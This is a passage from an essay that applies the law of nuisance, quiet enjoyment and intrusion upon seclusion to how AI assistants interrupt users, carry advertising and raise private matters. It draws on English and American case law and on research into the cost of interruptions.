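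In *Andreae v Selfridge* (1938), a hotel owner complained of noise and grit from the department store's building work, which is temporary by nature. Builders do not commit a nuisance if they take proper precautions, even when a neighbour loses some business, but Selfridge had not taken them. Sir Wilfrid Greene condemned the attitude "We will go on and do what we like until somebody complains". The company had to keep the disturbance to a minimum, even if this meant working more slowly or spending more, as long as the cost was not prohibitive.

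Greene suggested restricting the hours of work, limiting how much of a particular kind of work went on at once, and using technical means to reduce the inconvenience. An assistant can apply all three to notifications by holding messages outside certain hours, combining several into one, and delivering them silently. Greene's criticism of doing what one likes until somebody complains also applies to a company that turns every notification on by default and waits to see who turns them off.

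### Sensitive people and spiteful neighbours

In *Rogers v. Elliott*, a Massachusetts case of 1888, a man recovering from sunstroke had convulsions from the ringing of a church bell across the street. The priest knew this and kept ringing it. The court held that the priest was not liable, because the law measures a nuisance by its effect on ordinary people. Otherwise, the most sensitive person within earshot could decide whether a town had a church bell.

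The law still protects a sensitive person against noise that would disturb anyone. In *Emms v Polya* (1973), a London playwright sued over noise from conversion work next door. The judge thought the playwright expected more quiet than an ordinary Hampstead resident would, but found the noise excessive even by ordinary standards and awarded him £350.

The Court of Appeal's 2026 case shows how hard the line is to draw. Two brothers in Cornwall bred falcons close to land that a neighbour controlled. The neighbour knew the birds were especially sensitive in the breeding season. In spring 2022, building work took place on his land, a scaffolding business dropped metal poles, and a broken-down digger stood in the birds' sight with its bucket raised. Three falcons died and eggs were damaged, at a loss of £258,000.

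Lady Justice Whipple thought this was a nuisance, since breeding falcons was an ordinary use of land in that place despite the birds' sensitivity. Her two colleagues disagreed. Lord Justice Nugee compared the case with *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), in which a merchant could not recover damages for paper so delicate that mild warmth from the cellar below had spoiled it. But Nugee joined Whipple in holding the neighbour liable in negligence, because the neighbour knew that the work was likely to harm the birds and could have planned it around the breeding season.

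An assistant's designer should take more from that second ground than from *Rogers*. A church bell can't be adjusted for each listener, so it makes sense to set its hours for ordinary people. An assistant can easily treat each user differently. Its defaults should suit the ordinary user, but once Nadia has told her assistant that sudden sounds set off her migraines, the assistant has no good reason to keep treating her as the average recipient.

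Malice can also change the result. In *Christie v Davey* (1893), a music teacher's lessons and family concerts annoyed the man next door, who retaliated by whistling, shrieking and banging on trays. The judge granted an injunction against him and said he would have seen the matter differently if the noise had been innocent. In *Hollywood Silver Fox Farm v Emmett* (1936), a landowner fired guns on his own land near his neighbour's breeding foxes. He argued that fox farming was too unusual to deserve protection. As Whipple reads the case, the court never had to decide that point because the landowner had fired to cause harm.

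Malice has no exact counterpart here, because providers do not usually bear grudges against their users. It is more useful to ask whether a message disturbs people as a side effect or depends on disturbing them. Suppose a provider's experiments show that more people open a message at bedtime, because they are holding their phones and are half attentive after a child's story. If the provider moves its messages to bedtime for that reason, it is using the interruption to get them opened. A drafter can test for this by asking whether the provider would still want to send the message if the message could not interrupt anyone.

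### Ordinary use and the Tate's viewing gallery

English law differs from the Restatement, which weighs harm against utility, and *Fearn* is now the leading English case. The Tate Modern museum in London had opened a public viewing gallery about 34 metres from a block of flats with glass walls. Roughly half a million people a year visited the gallery, and many looked into the flats, waved or took photographs, some of which they posted online. Five residents sued. They lost at trial and on appeal, but won in the Supreme Court by three votes to two.

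Under the test Lord Leggatt set out for the majority, a court first decides whether the defendant has substantially interfered with the ordinary use of the claimant's land, judging "substantially" by the standards of an average person. If so, the defendant is liable unless it shows that its use of its own land was common and ordinary, and made with proper consideration for its neighbours. Living in a glass-walled flat is an ordinary use of land in that part of London, but running a public viewing platform is not, even for a museum.

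Each visitor's glance was trivial, and Lord Leggatt agreed that people must put up with neighbours who can see in. The nuisance came from the Tate's decision to invite a continual stream of strangers to a place where many would predictably stare. Likewise, no single notification does much harm, so the drafter should judge the policy that produces all of them.

The Supreme Court rejected two arguments that the Tate had won with at trial. The residents could have lowered their blinds, but the majority held that the victim of an abnormal use need not take steps to avoid it. The public's enjoyment of the view did not excuse the Tate either, because public benefit affects only the remedy. Lord Leggatt relied here on Baron Bramwell, a judge in the 1862 case of *Bamford v Turnley*, who pointed out that the public consists of individuals. If an activity brings more gain than loss, the people who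 gain can afford to compensate the people who lose.

The law tolerates ordinary uses because they are reciprocal, a principle Bramwell called "give and take, live and let live". In *Southwark v Tanner* (2001), tenants in badly insulated flats could hear their neighbours' televisions, babies and quarrels. They had no claim because they made the same noises themselves, and if normal living were a nuisance, everyone in the building would be committing one.

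This justification hardly applies to a provider. Nadia cannot interrupt the company as it interrupts her, and the company suffers nothing from the messages it sends. She does benefit from the alerts she asked for, which are the closest thing an assistant has to an ordinary use. But the provider cannot justify other interruptions by appealing to give and take, because only Nadia bears them.

### What interruptions cost

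Judges estimated the harm from witnesses' accounts, while psychologists and computer scientists have measured parts of it. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, gave 48 people a set of office emails to answer and interrupted some of them with questions by telephone or instant message. The people they interrupted answered the emails faster and no worse than the others, but reported more stress, frustration, effort and time pressure. A provider that measured only output would conclude that interruptions are harmless or even useful.

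A message can distract people who never look at it. *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification* (Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert, 2015) reports an experiment in which people performed a task that needed constant attention while some of them received calls or texts. Those who received them performed worse even though they did not touch their phones, and the drop was about as large as other studies had found when people used their phones. Counting only the notifications that users open therefore misses much of the distraction.

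Interruptions are less frustrating when they are well timed. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks*, Iqbal and Bailey (2008) built a system that predicted breaks in people's work and held notifications until then. Users were less frustrated and responded faster than when notifications arrived immediately. The system predicted breaks reasonably well but had trouble distinguishing major ones from minor ones.

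Complete silence also has drawbacks. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), by Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, describes a two-week experiment that assigned 237 people to receive their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. Those who got them three times a day felt more attentive, more productive and more in control of their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who received none had few of these benefits and were more anxious about what they might be missing. The results were self-reported and covered all their apps together, so the study does not establish that three times a day is right for an assistant.

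Experiments on proactive assistants, which offer help without being asked, have had similarly mixed results. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers use three versions of an AI helper. One answered only when asked. The other two also offered help unprompted, and one of these showed where it was working and what it was doing. Programmers worked more efficiently with the proactive versions but found them disruptive. Showing the assistant's activity reduced the disruption, perhaps because its offers were less startling when programmers could see what it was doing.

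Deciding when to offer help is a separate skill from giving it. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected records of people's computer activity and asked human judges which offers of help they would accept. They used the answers to train a model, and built a set of 6,790 events for training models to anticipate needs. Their best model scored about 66 per cent on a measure that penalises both unwanted offers and missed opportunities. Models have improved greatly since then, but the difficulty remains, because whether Nadia wants help at a given moment depends partly on things no computer records.

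### A worked example

The following figures are invented, and serve only to illustrate the method. Suppose the assistant learns something while Nadia is busy. It can tell her now or wait for her next break. Let *p* be the probability that the matter is real, and *L* the extra loss she would suffer, if it is real, from hearing about it at the break instead of now. Let *C* be the extra cost of telling her now. Interrupting is worthwhile when

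*p* × *L* > *C*.

At 8:10 Nadia is in the middle of a letter, and she will probably pause at 8:40. Reading a message takes her a minute whenever it comes, but if it comes now she will need another four minutes to find her place again. If her time is worth 20p a minute, *C* is 80p.

Her bank now flags a payment that has a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If it is, a half-hour delay will add an average of £40 to her loss. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × £40, or £8, which is ten times the 80p cost of interrupting her, so the assistant should tell her now. A change in the insurer's opening hours has a 50 per cent chance of mattering to her that evening, and hearing about it late would then cost her 30p in inconvenience. The expected loss is 15p, less than the cost of interrupting her, so the message should wait. She loses nothing if the "weekly reflection" waits, so even a slight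 interruption would not be justified.

Now suppose twelve messages arrive over a four-hour evening, and the expected loss from waiting is £1 for each. Each passes the test by 20p, so an assistant that judges them separately sends all twelve, apparently saving Nadia £12 at a cost of £9.60.

That would be correct if the costs of interruptions simply added up, but the letter needs half an hour of unbroken work, and twelve evenly spaced messages leave her less than twenty minutes at a stretch. She doesn't finish, and giving up part of another evening costs her a further £10. The total cost is £19.60, so the twelve messages leave her £7.60 worse off, though each seemed worth sending. If the assistant had sent only three, she would have had nearly an hour between them, finished the letter, and ended up 60p better off.

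*C* depends on how many interruptions have already come, so treating it as fixed is a mistake. An assistant needs a running total for the day, ideally one that includes the other apps on the phone, since Nadia's concentration takes just as long to recover when the next interruption comes from a different company. The calculation also leaves out the stress that Mark, Gudith and Klocke found in people who lost no time. And if the provider earns money when she opens messages, it has a reason to overestimate *p* and *L*. Someone should therefore check the estimates against what happened, for instance by seeing whether about a fifth of the payments given a 20 per cent chance of fraud were fraudulent.

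### Where the American and English tests disagree

The calculation weighs harms and benefits to one person. The Restatement counts benefits to everyone, which is its main disagreement with *Fearn*. Suppose the provider's assistants ask users about their health every evening at dinnertime for three months, with a sound that repeats until they answer. The answers help doctors detect an epidemic early. An American judge could find no nuisance under the balancing limb of section 826 because the public benefit outweighs the disturbance. Under *Fearn*, the public benefit is irrelevant to whether there is a nuisance. If the disturbance is substantial, and surveying the population is not an ordinary use of an assistant that people installed to write letters, the provider has committed a nuisance and the survey's value affects only the remedy.

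The tests also treat self-protection differently. The Restatement counts the burden of avoiding the harm, so a judge applying it would ask how easily Nadia could have silenced the messages. Under *Fearn*, her ability to silence them would not excuse an abnormal practice, just as the residents' blinds did not excuse the Tate. A settings menu would therefore help a provider's defense more under the Restatement than under *Fearn*. The law on refusals covers how the assistant should respond once Nadia has used that menu.

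The English test is sometimes more permissive. Suppose the man in the next flat chats with his own assistant every evening at a normal volume, and Nadia hears enough through a thin wall to lose her place in her coursework. As in *Southwark v Tanner*, he is using his flat in an ordinary and considerate way, so she has no claim in England. An American judge could weigh her studies against his chat and consider that he owns headphones. She might still lose, because American courts also expect people to endure what a New Hampshire judgment called the "customary interferences" of life in society, but the result would depend on the weighing.

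Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, a chapter for law students, describes two views of nuisance law. In the first, a court finds where one owner's rights end and another's begin. In the second, the judge acts as a regulator and decides whose interests should prevail. *Fearn* is closer to the first view and the Restatement to the second, though opinion is divided in both countries. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the two dissenting judges in *Fearn* preferred a standard of objective reasonableness, under which it mattered that the residents could take normal measures to screen their flats.

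The *Fearn* approach is better for deciding which kinds of message an assistant may interrupt people with at all. A court has an impartial judge to weigh the utility of the defendant's conduct, but a provider would be weighing the utility of its own, and it will seldom find its purposes trivial. Under *Fearn*, the provider has to answer a narrower question, whether people installed the assistant to receive this kind of message, which is harder to answer in its own favour. Balancing is more useful afterwards, for deciding whether an acceptable message should arrive now or later. Since the *Fearn* standard can loosen as people get used to being pestered, the drafter should define ordinary use by what users say they want the assistant for.

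### Stopping the practice or paying for it

A provider that finds one of its practices at fault can stop it or compensate the people it disturbs. New York's highest court faced the same choice in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), where neighbours of a cement works near Albany complained of dirt, smoke and vibration. The works had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court granted an injunction that would end as soon as the company paid them for those losses. A dissenting judge objected that this licensed a continuing wrong for a fee.

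English judges long shared that objection. In *Shelfer* (1895), a case about vibrations from an electricity company's engines, Lord Justice Lindley refused to let the court become "a tribunal for legalizing wrongful acts". A court could award damages instead of an injunction mainly where a small payment would be adequate and an injunction would be oppressive.

The UK Supreme Court relaxed this rule in *Coventry and others v Lawrence and another* (2014), a case about noise from a stadium in the Suffolk countryside that held speedway races. According to CMS's *Private Nuisance and Public Interest*, a law firm's note on the case, Lord Neuberger said that a successful claimant can expect an injunction, but that the court may award damages instead if the defendant shows they are appropriate, and should consider the public interest when deciding this. Lord Sumption thought damages ordinarily adequate,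 while Lord Mance replied that most people value an undisturbed home for reasons that have little to do with money. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the court restored the trial judge's injunction but left it suspended because the neighbours' house had burned down and not yet been rebuilt. The injunction had limited the level of noise, as the court noted in a later judgment.

The remedy in *Boomer*, damages instead of an injunction, suits few notifications. The cement company could not have cut its dust enough without closing, whereas a provider can withdraw the "weekly reflection" in an afternoon and lose only the visits it brought. Fair compensation is also hard to set, because a pound off the subscription may be enough for a user who was browsing when the phone buzzed but far too little for one who had just got a baby to sleep. The dissenting judge in *Boomer* feared that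 damages would license a continuing wrong, and a provider that chooses the amount may likewise come to treat payment as a cheap licence to interrupt.

Payment makes more sense when the interruption has real value to other people and cannot easily be made quieter or postponed. The epidemic survey might qualify, since answers that arrive a week late would be of little use. The provider could pay those who take part and let everyone else decline. This would also test whether the survey is worth the disturbance, because a provider unwilling to pay even a small sum for each answer probably does not believe it is.

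A third option is often less burdensome than either. The Supreme Court sent the question of what the Tate must do back to the High Court. The trial judge had already mentioned that the museum might install louvres, slats that would have blocked the view into the flats without closing the gallery. For most of what an assistant has to tell Nadia, the equivalent is a silent line on the screen that is there when she next looks.

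## What a provider owes its users: the promise of quiet enjoyment

Making the paid-plan offer silent would not have helped Nadia, because it covered the screen where she meant to write her letter. The offer also came from the company that provided the assistant. That company is in the position of a landlord, who is legally bound by a promise not to interfere with a tenant's use of the property.

Lawyers call this promise the covenant of quiet enjoyment, a covenant being a formal promise in a lease or other deed. People also use the phrase loosely for the peace of a home, and Caputo took it for the title of a study that relies heavily on nuisance cases. The covenant is narrower because it belongs to a contract. It binds only the landlord and those whose rights come from the landlord, so a stranger who disturbs the tenant does not breach it. Nuisance and breach of the covenant often overlap,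 and Estates Gazette, a property magazine, notes that in many cases courts have held a landlord liable for both.

### What the landlord promises

The leading English authority on the covenant for quiet enjoyment is the House of Lords' decision in *London Borough of Southwark et al. v. Mills et al* (1999), also called *Southwark v Tanner*, the case of the badly insulated flats. The tenants had relied on the covenant as well as on nuisance. Lord Hoffmann explained that the covenant forbids the landlord, and anyone lawfully claiming under him, to interfere substantially with the tenant's possession, including her ability to use the place in an ordinary lawful way. "Quiet" is an old conveyancing term and does not refer to noise as such, although noise can be an interference.

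The tenants lost because the flats had no sound insulation when they took them. The covenant does not guarantee that premises suit a particular purpose, and it does not cover things the landlord did before the letting, even if the effects continue. *Covenant for quiet enjoyment* (Waterson and Lee, 2000) quotes Lord Millett on what the opposite result might have cost. Insulation averaged £8,000 a flat on one estate, and Southwark needed £1.271 billion to modernise all its housing but had less than £55 million a year for major schemes. He thought elected bodies should set spending priorities.

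By the same reasoning, a user who takes a free assistant with a weaker model cannot rely on quiet enjoyment to demand a stronger one. The wrong date in Nadia's letter was a defect that the provider should fix, but nobody was interfering with her use of the assistant. However, unlike a tenant, who can usually inspect a flat before signing, a user cannot check in advance what advertisements she will see next month. A drafter should therefore treat a practice as part of what the user accepted only if she knew about it or could easily have found out.

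The Court of Appeal's *Kenny v Preen* (1962) shows what a landlord may not do to a tenant. Mr Preen wanted his tenant, Mrs Kenny, out of two rooms in London. He gave her notice to quit, and her solicitors replied that the Rent Acts protected her. He ignored them and wrote to her directly, threatening over several months to evict her and remove her belongings. He also repeatedly knocked on her door and shouted that he would put her furniture in the street.

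Lord Justice Pearson held that a landlord who believes a tenancy has ended may say so "frequently, emphatically and even rudely", and may threaten to go to court. Preen had gone further and tried to drive Mrs Kenny out by intimidation. Pearson thought that this broke the covenant even without physical interference, and that the knocking was physical interference in any case. The interference was substantial because Preen persisted with it and it came on top of the letters. Pearson also said that to "enjoy" premises means to exercise a right and have its full benefit, rather than to take pleasure in it.

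This last point gives a drafter a better test than whether the offer on Nadia's screen annoys her. The test under the covenant would be whether she can still get her letter written. *Kenny* also helps to separate acceptable upselling from unacceptable upselling. A provider may tell free users that the paid plan is better, or that the free one will close in March. It comes closer to Preen's method if it sets out to make the free plan so tiresome that people give it up, with an offer every time they open it and a refusal button that takes five seconds to appear. The wrong is much smaller because nobody is threatening to evict Nadia, but in both cases whoever granted the use is trying to wear down someone who is entitled to it.

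### Interference by other people

American tenants can also respond to a serious breach by leaving. Under the doctrine of *constructive eviction*, a landlord who deprives a tenant of the use of the premises has in effect evicted her, and she can stop paying rent. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case *Blackett v. Olanoff* (1977), landlords sued residential tenants for rent. The landlords had let a nearby building as a cocktail lounge, and its music went on into the early morning. The trial judge found the tenants "very substantially deprived" of quiet enjoyment. The tenants' defence succeeded because the landlords could have controlled the noise and did not, even though they had not intended the disturbance.

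English courts protect tenants less when the disturbance comes from another tenant. The barrister Stephen Jourdan explains in *Tenants' Remedies against Landlords* that the landlord is generally liable in nuisance only if he authorised the disturbance or if it came from somewhere he still controlled, such as a shared passage. In one case, a council tenant repeatedly flooded the flat below with sewage and chanted late at night. The council was not liable for failing to stop her, a result one judge called deplorable.

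A provider that sells advertising inside a conversation would fail either country's test. It lets the advertiser in, decides when the advertisement appears and can remove it, so it cannot tell Nadia to take her complaint to the advertiser. If she follows a link to an insurer's website and sees a pop-up there, the provider does not control that pop-up, but it should still consider whether to keep sending people to the site.

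### Undermining what one has granted

Under a related rule, *non-derogation from grant*, anyone who grants a right may not then take away its substance. Jourdan illustrates it with *Chartered Trust v Davies* (1997), in which a landlord let a shop in a mall and four years later let the next unit to a pawnbroker. The pawnbroker's customers waited outside the first shop, in a part of the mall that the landlord controlled, and put off passing shoppers. The Court of Appeal held that the landlord had made the shop materially less fit for its purpose, and that the tenant could end the lease. Lord Justice Henry described the rule as one of "common honesty". The rule's scope depends on what both parties could reasonably have had in mind when they made the agreement.

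The House of Lords applied similar reasoning to cars. In *British Leyland Motor Corporation Ltd v Armstrong Patents Co Ltd* (1986), a car maker tried to use copyright to stop another company from making spare parts. Lord Templeman said that every car owner has the right to repair their car, and that the maker could not withhold this right through its contract with the first buyer. Later judges have been reluctant to extend the decision, and it concerned people who owned their cars, whereas Nadia only has permission to use a service that someone else runs.

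The rule is still useful because the drafter must state the purpose for which the provider offered the assistant. The best evidence of that purpose is what the provider told people when inviting them to sign up. If the provider promised help with paperwork and everyday decisions, the drafter can ask whether each commercial practice makes the assistant materially less fit to give that help.

An advertisement beside Nadia's finished letter does not make the letter worse. A commission that changes which insurer the assistant recommends does more damage, because it deprives her of the reliable comparison she wanted. Prompts to stay can also make an assistant less fit for its purpose, as when Nadia uses it to finish tasks and it keeps proposing new versions of a letter that was ready twenty minutes ago. Hidden influence on her opinions is also a problem of persuasion and needs its own rules, and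 pleas made as she leaves raise the separate question of how an assistant should take a refusal.

### Advertising in assistants

The campaign group Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* argues that advertising will probably be central to the business of many assistants, because Google and Meta earn their money from it and Amazon earns money from placing products. In its example, Layla signs up for a boxing class, and her assistant offers her equipment that fits her budget and will arrive in time. She wonders whether the products are good or just advertised, but buys them because she is short of time. Privacy International wants users to be able to see why an assistant made a recommendation, turn off personalised ones and examine how the assistant makes money.

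By early 2026, two of the main providers had taken opposite positions on advertising. In January, OpenAI said it would test advertisements in the United States in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its cheapest paid plan, but not in its more expensive plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. In February, Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Companies revise such policies, so a drafter should check the current terms.

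OpenAI's promise to keep advertisers from influencing answers closely matches the rule against derogation, since it protects what people came for. It is harder for an outsider to check than a promise to carry no advertisements, because each user sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. A tester inside the company could ask the assistant the same insurance question a thousand times while an insurer is paying for advertisements and a thousand times while it is not, then compare how often the assistant recommends that insurer.

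Advertising can also benefit users by funding a service that some of them could not otherwise afford. A provider that banned advertising might have to charge everyone or offer free users a worse model. Quiet enjoyment doesn't require such a ban. A landlord may let a flat above a busy bar, provided the tenant knows about the bar and the rent reflects it.

### When the user has agreed to it

The provider's lawyer can answer that Nadia accepted terms that let the company change the service and show her promotions, and that if she is on the free plan, she gives her attention in exchange for the service.

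The first half of that answer is weaker than it looks, at least by the standards of leases. Nearly Legal's *Works and quiet enjoyment* (2017) describes *Timothy Taylor v Mayfair House* (2016). An art gallery had a twenty-year lease of the lower floors of a building. The lease promised quiet enjoyment, but it also let the landlord rebuild as it thought fit, "even if" the work materially affected the gallery's premises or their use. When the landlord remodelled the flats above, it wrapped the gallery in scaffolding and put hoists outside the doors. At times the noise forced the staff to wear headphones or close the gallery.

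The gallery won despite the clause. The judge held that the landlord could build but had to take all reasonable steps to minimise the disturbance, and that it had not done so. The landlord had shown the gallery a scaffolding design that experts thought would have been much less disruptive than the one it used, and it had made no attempt to plan the noisy work with its tenant. The judge could also take into account that the landlord was doing the work for its own benefit and not to repair the building.

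In *Landlord's Works*, the barrister Katharine Holland compares this with an earlier case, *Goldmile v Lechouritis* (2003), in which the landlord behaved better. It sent the tenant, who ran a restaurant, the full estimate before starting repairs. When he objected that the work would spoil his Christmas trade, it waited until March. Holland also notes that a court may consider what the tenant knew about planned works when the lease began, and whether the landlord offered compensation.

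A provider that follows these cases would treat its permission to advertise as limited to considerate advertising. It could put a sponsored line below the finished letter instead of covering the blank page, and wait to offer the paid plan until Nadia had done what she came to do. It would have more latitude for routine maintenance than for promotion, because maintenance also benefits users.

A court might not impose any of this on a provider. The gallery had a valuable lease and could afford to litigate, and its landlord had expressly promised quiet enjoyment while reserving the right to build. A provider's terms may contain no such promise. Even in leases, the protection depends on the wording. According to FindLaw's *Quiet Enjoyment in Commercial Leases*, American law implies the covenant when a lease doesn't mention it, but an express covenant can give the tenant fewer rights than the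 implied one.

### Attention as payment

*Attention Capitalism* (Newman, 2026) examines how American contract, property, privacy, tax and competition law treat services that people receive in exchange for attention. John Newman, a law professor who formerly oversaw the US Federal Trade Commission's competition cases against Amazon and Meta, argues that the law has consistently favoured the companies that provide these services.

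In contract law, he finds that courts treat the same exchange in two incompatible ways. A contract normally requires *consideration*, meaning that each side gives something of value. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2016), a California court enforced YouTube's terms against a user, which implies that she had given something. Yet the court justified a clause limiting YouTube's liability by saying that the company offered its service "for free". In 2014, when Google's revenue was $66 billion, another court reasoned in *Song fi v. Google* that YouTube needed to choose where users could sue it because millions of them uploaded videos without charge.

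The contradiction is less complete than Newman suggests. A judge who calls a service "free" may mean only that no money changed hands, and may still find consideration in, for example, the user's permission to show her video. But then the user gave something in exchange for the service, and the lack of a money price is a poor reason to enforce a harsh term against her.

Courts have also declined to count attention as a loss. In the *DoubleClick* case of 2001, internet users sued an advertising company under a computer crime statute that required "damage or loss". They argued that they had lost attention because the company tracked them to target advertisements at them. The judge replied that television viewers do not usually think anyone has unjustly taken the value of their attention, and saw no reason to treat websites differently. Newman counts more than 1,600 citations of the decision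 and reports that judges regularly invoke it when they dismiss claims. He objects that targeted advertisements may be more distracting than broadcast ones. This objection is stronger for an assistant, whose advertisements can respond to the sentence a user has just typed.

If the provider's lawyer is right that attention is the price, then a provider that doubles its advertisements has doubled what it charges. Users have not agreed to every such increase, just as a tenant who pays rent has not agreed to pay whatever the landlord later demands. Newman gives an example from radio. After Congress relaxed limits on station ownership in 1996, one company grew from at most forty stations to more than 1,200 in six years. With fewer competitors, owners broadcast more advertisements. Listeners still paid no money, but they got less programming for each hour they listened.

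Damages calculated as a share of the price would not help users on a free plan. In the gallery's case, the judge awarded a rebate of 20 per cent of the rent, although the gallery's profits had risen during the works. If a provider spoiled a £20 monthly subscription to the same degree, Nadia would be owed £4 a month, but on the free plan she would be owed nothing. An injunction may be a better remedy. In *Kenny*, the court cut Mrs Kenny's damages from £100 to £2 because she had lost no money, but kept the injunction. Free users similarly have no subscription to refund, so they need the provider to stop.

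Newman would base reform on public measures rather than individual rights to attention. His proposals include limits on how much attention companies may take, taxes on selling it and a ban on some one-sided terms. His scepticism about individual rights is reasonable, because a right to leave does little for users if every rival adds advertisements in the same month. A provider can still adopt one of his ideas voluntarily by publishing a maximum number of advertisements per conversation, so that users at least know the limit.

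### One suggestion in three services

The time when a user learns of an interference therefore matters a great deal. For example, Nadia has finished her letter, and a single line below it, labelled as an advertisement, names another insurer that sells home cover. The insurer has paid for the line but has not influenced the letter or any advice.

The first service is free, and the provider told her on the sign-up page that labelled advertisements would appear below some answers. She accepted the suggestion when she signed up, as the tenants in *Southwark* accepted thin walls when they took their flats, so she has no complaint under this promise. The announcement also limits what the provider may do. If the provider moves the advertisement into the middle of her draft, it acts like the gallery's landlord, who showed the tenant one scaffolding design and built another.

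In the second service she pays £20 a month. If the provider sold the plan as free of advertising, the suggestion breaks an express promise and no analogy is needed. If it clearly announced advertisements in a cheaper paid plan, she has accepted them just as a free user would. The difficult case is a paid plan whose terms don't mention advertising. Because she pays for the service, she can reasonably assume that she doesn't also have to give her attention to advertisers. The drafter should resolve the doubt in her favour and keep the advertisement out until the provider has told her about it and she has agreed.

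The third service was free and had no advertisements when Nadia joined. A year later, the provider changes its terms and the suggestion appears. Privacy International warns that an assistant's maker can change how the assistant handles people's data through a software update or a new policy. The maker can add advertising just as easily. If the provider promised to carry no advertising for a fixed period, it should keep that promise, as a landlord must until the lease runs out. If it promised nothing about the future, a free user is more like a guest than a tenant, and a homeowner can usually ask a guest to leave after reasonable notice. A provider that may close its free service may presumably also offer it on new terms.

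But the provider should not rely on how hard it is for her to leave. After a year the assistant holds her drafts, her correspondence with the insurer and much of what it needs to know to help her, all of which she would lose if she left in a hurry. The provider should tell her some weeks ahead what advertisements will appear and where, let her take her work elsewhere in a form that another assistant can read, and start the advertisements only after those weeks have passed. If she is halfway through a claim when the change takes effect, the provider should let her finish it on the old terms.

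## Which private matters to raise: intrusion upon seclusion

The assistant's question about Nadia's sister was one line in the middle of a letter Nadia had asked for help with. It made no sound and covered nothing on her screen, so there would be little wrong with it under the tests for nuisance and quiet enjoyment. Nadia would object that the quarrel was hers to bring up. Intrusion upon seclusion comes closest to that complaint, although judges developed it mainly for cases where people tapped telephones or read other people's papers.

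### From Warren and Brandeis to the Restatement

In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis presented privacy as the next step in a long expansion of the common law. Courts had at first protected people only from physical attack, then from threats, and later from noise, smells and smoke under nuisance law, a forerunner of the right Warren and Brandeis wanted. They called it the right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from Judge Thomas Cooley.

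Warren and Brandeis drew much of their evidence from disputes over unpublished work. Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own pleasure, and an English court forbade publishing even a description of them. Copyright could not explain that result, because a description does not reproduce the pictures. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts were protecting each person's power to decide how far to share thoughts and feelings. People who confide in someone generally keep the power to limit how much further the information is shared.

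In 1960 the law dean William Prosser sorted the American privacy cases into four groups and called one of them "intrusion". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists the same four wrongs: intrusion, using someone's name or likeness, publicising their private life, and presenting them to the public in a false light. Under its section 652B, a person is liable for intentionally intruding, "physically or otherwise", on someone's solitude or private concerns if a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive.

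### The elements of the tort

The intruder must act intentionally, and a provider that instructs its assistant to ask about users' families intends those questions. In *Jones v Tsige* (2012), the Court of Appeal for Ontario recognised the tort, extended it to reckless intrusions, and awarded Sandra Jones $10,000. Winnie Tsige, a bank employee who was living with Jones's former husband, had looked at Jones's accounts at least 174 times in four years. Tsige's job gave her access to the bank's records, but she had used it for her own purposes. Similarly, an assistant's permission to hold what Nadia has told it does not settle what it may do with the information.

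The claim also requires an intrusion, which need not involve entering a room. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1965), the New Hampshire Supreme Court allowed a claim by a married couple whose landlord had hidden a listening device in their bedroom. The couple did not have to show that he had published anything or even, as LexPlug's *Hamberger v. Eastman* explains, that he had overheard anything. Under the commentary to section 652B, an intrusion is likewise complete without publication. A provider therefore cannot answer a complaint about prying by pointing out that the assistant told nobody else.

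Consent obtained by pretence may not protect an intruder from liability. A Harvard summary of privacy cases describes *Dietemann v. Time* (1971), in which employees of *Life* magazine posed as patients to enter the home of a man practising medicine without a licence. They secretly photographed and recorded him, and the court held that this invaded his privacy. An assistant would be doing something uncomfortably similar if it took the tone of a concerned friend and asked Nadia how she was feeling so that its provider could choose which advertisements to show her.

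Intrusion upon seclusion must involve a private matter. The leading discussion is in *Nader v. General Motors Corp.* (1970), where the New York Court of Appeals applied District of Columbia law. Ralph Nader, a critic of car safety, accused General Motors of trying to intimidate him into silence. He said its agents had questioned his acquaintances, followed him, sent women to entrap him, made threatening calls at odd hours and tapped his telephone. The court held that wiretapping, if proved, was clearly an invasion of privacy, but that questioning his acquaintances was not, because he had presumably told them what they knew about him and taken the risk that they would repeat it.

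Following him in public was harder to classify. One agent allegedly came close enough to him in a bank to see the denominations of the notes he was withdrawing. The court held that his being in a bank did not entitle anyone to find out how much money he took, but that he could not complain if any casual observer could have seen it. Privacy therefore depends on how a person behaves as well as where they are. Nadia may mention her sister in a conversation about a birthday present without inviting questions about the quarrel.

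Finally, the intrusion must be highly offensive to a reasonable person. This excludes most awkward questions between people who know each other. The Ontario court gave health and financial records, sexual practices, diaries and private correspondence as examples of matters where an intrusion could be serious enough. People tell assistants about all of these, so an assistant's questions will often touch on sensitive enough subjects, but the way it asks will seldom be highly offensive, at least the first time.

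### From a few telephone calls to one text

Under the Restatement's commentary, someone who knocks at a debtor's door, or telephones two or three times to demand payment, is not liable. The caller becomes liable only when the calls are so persistent and frequent that they amount to "a course of hounding the plaintiff".

This comment became important when people sued over unwanted text messages. In 1991 Congress restricted automated calls to people who had not agreed to them, and allowed recipients to sue for at least $500 per violation. But a federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. When the injury is intangible, judges ask whether it has a close relationship to a harm that courts have traditionally recognised, so they had to decide which older wrong an unwanted text resembled.

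John Salcedo received one text offering a 10 per cent discount from a lawyer he had once used. In *Salcedo v. Hanna* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not a concrete injury. The judges compared the text to a flyer briefly waved in a pedestrian's face. They thought Salcedo's argument would equate opening a person's private mail with sending him a postcard. The court insisted that it was assessing the quality of the harm and not its size, but several of its reasons concerned size. It called the annoyance brief and inconsequential, and suggested that wasted time must last longer than a few seconds to count.

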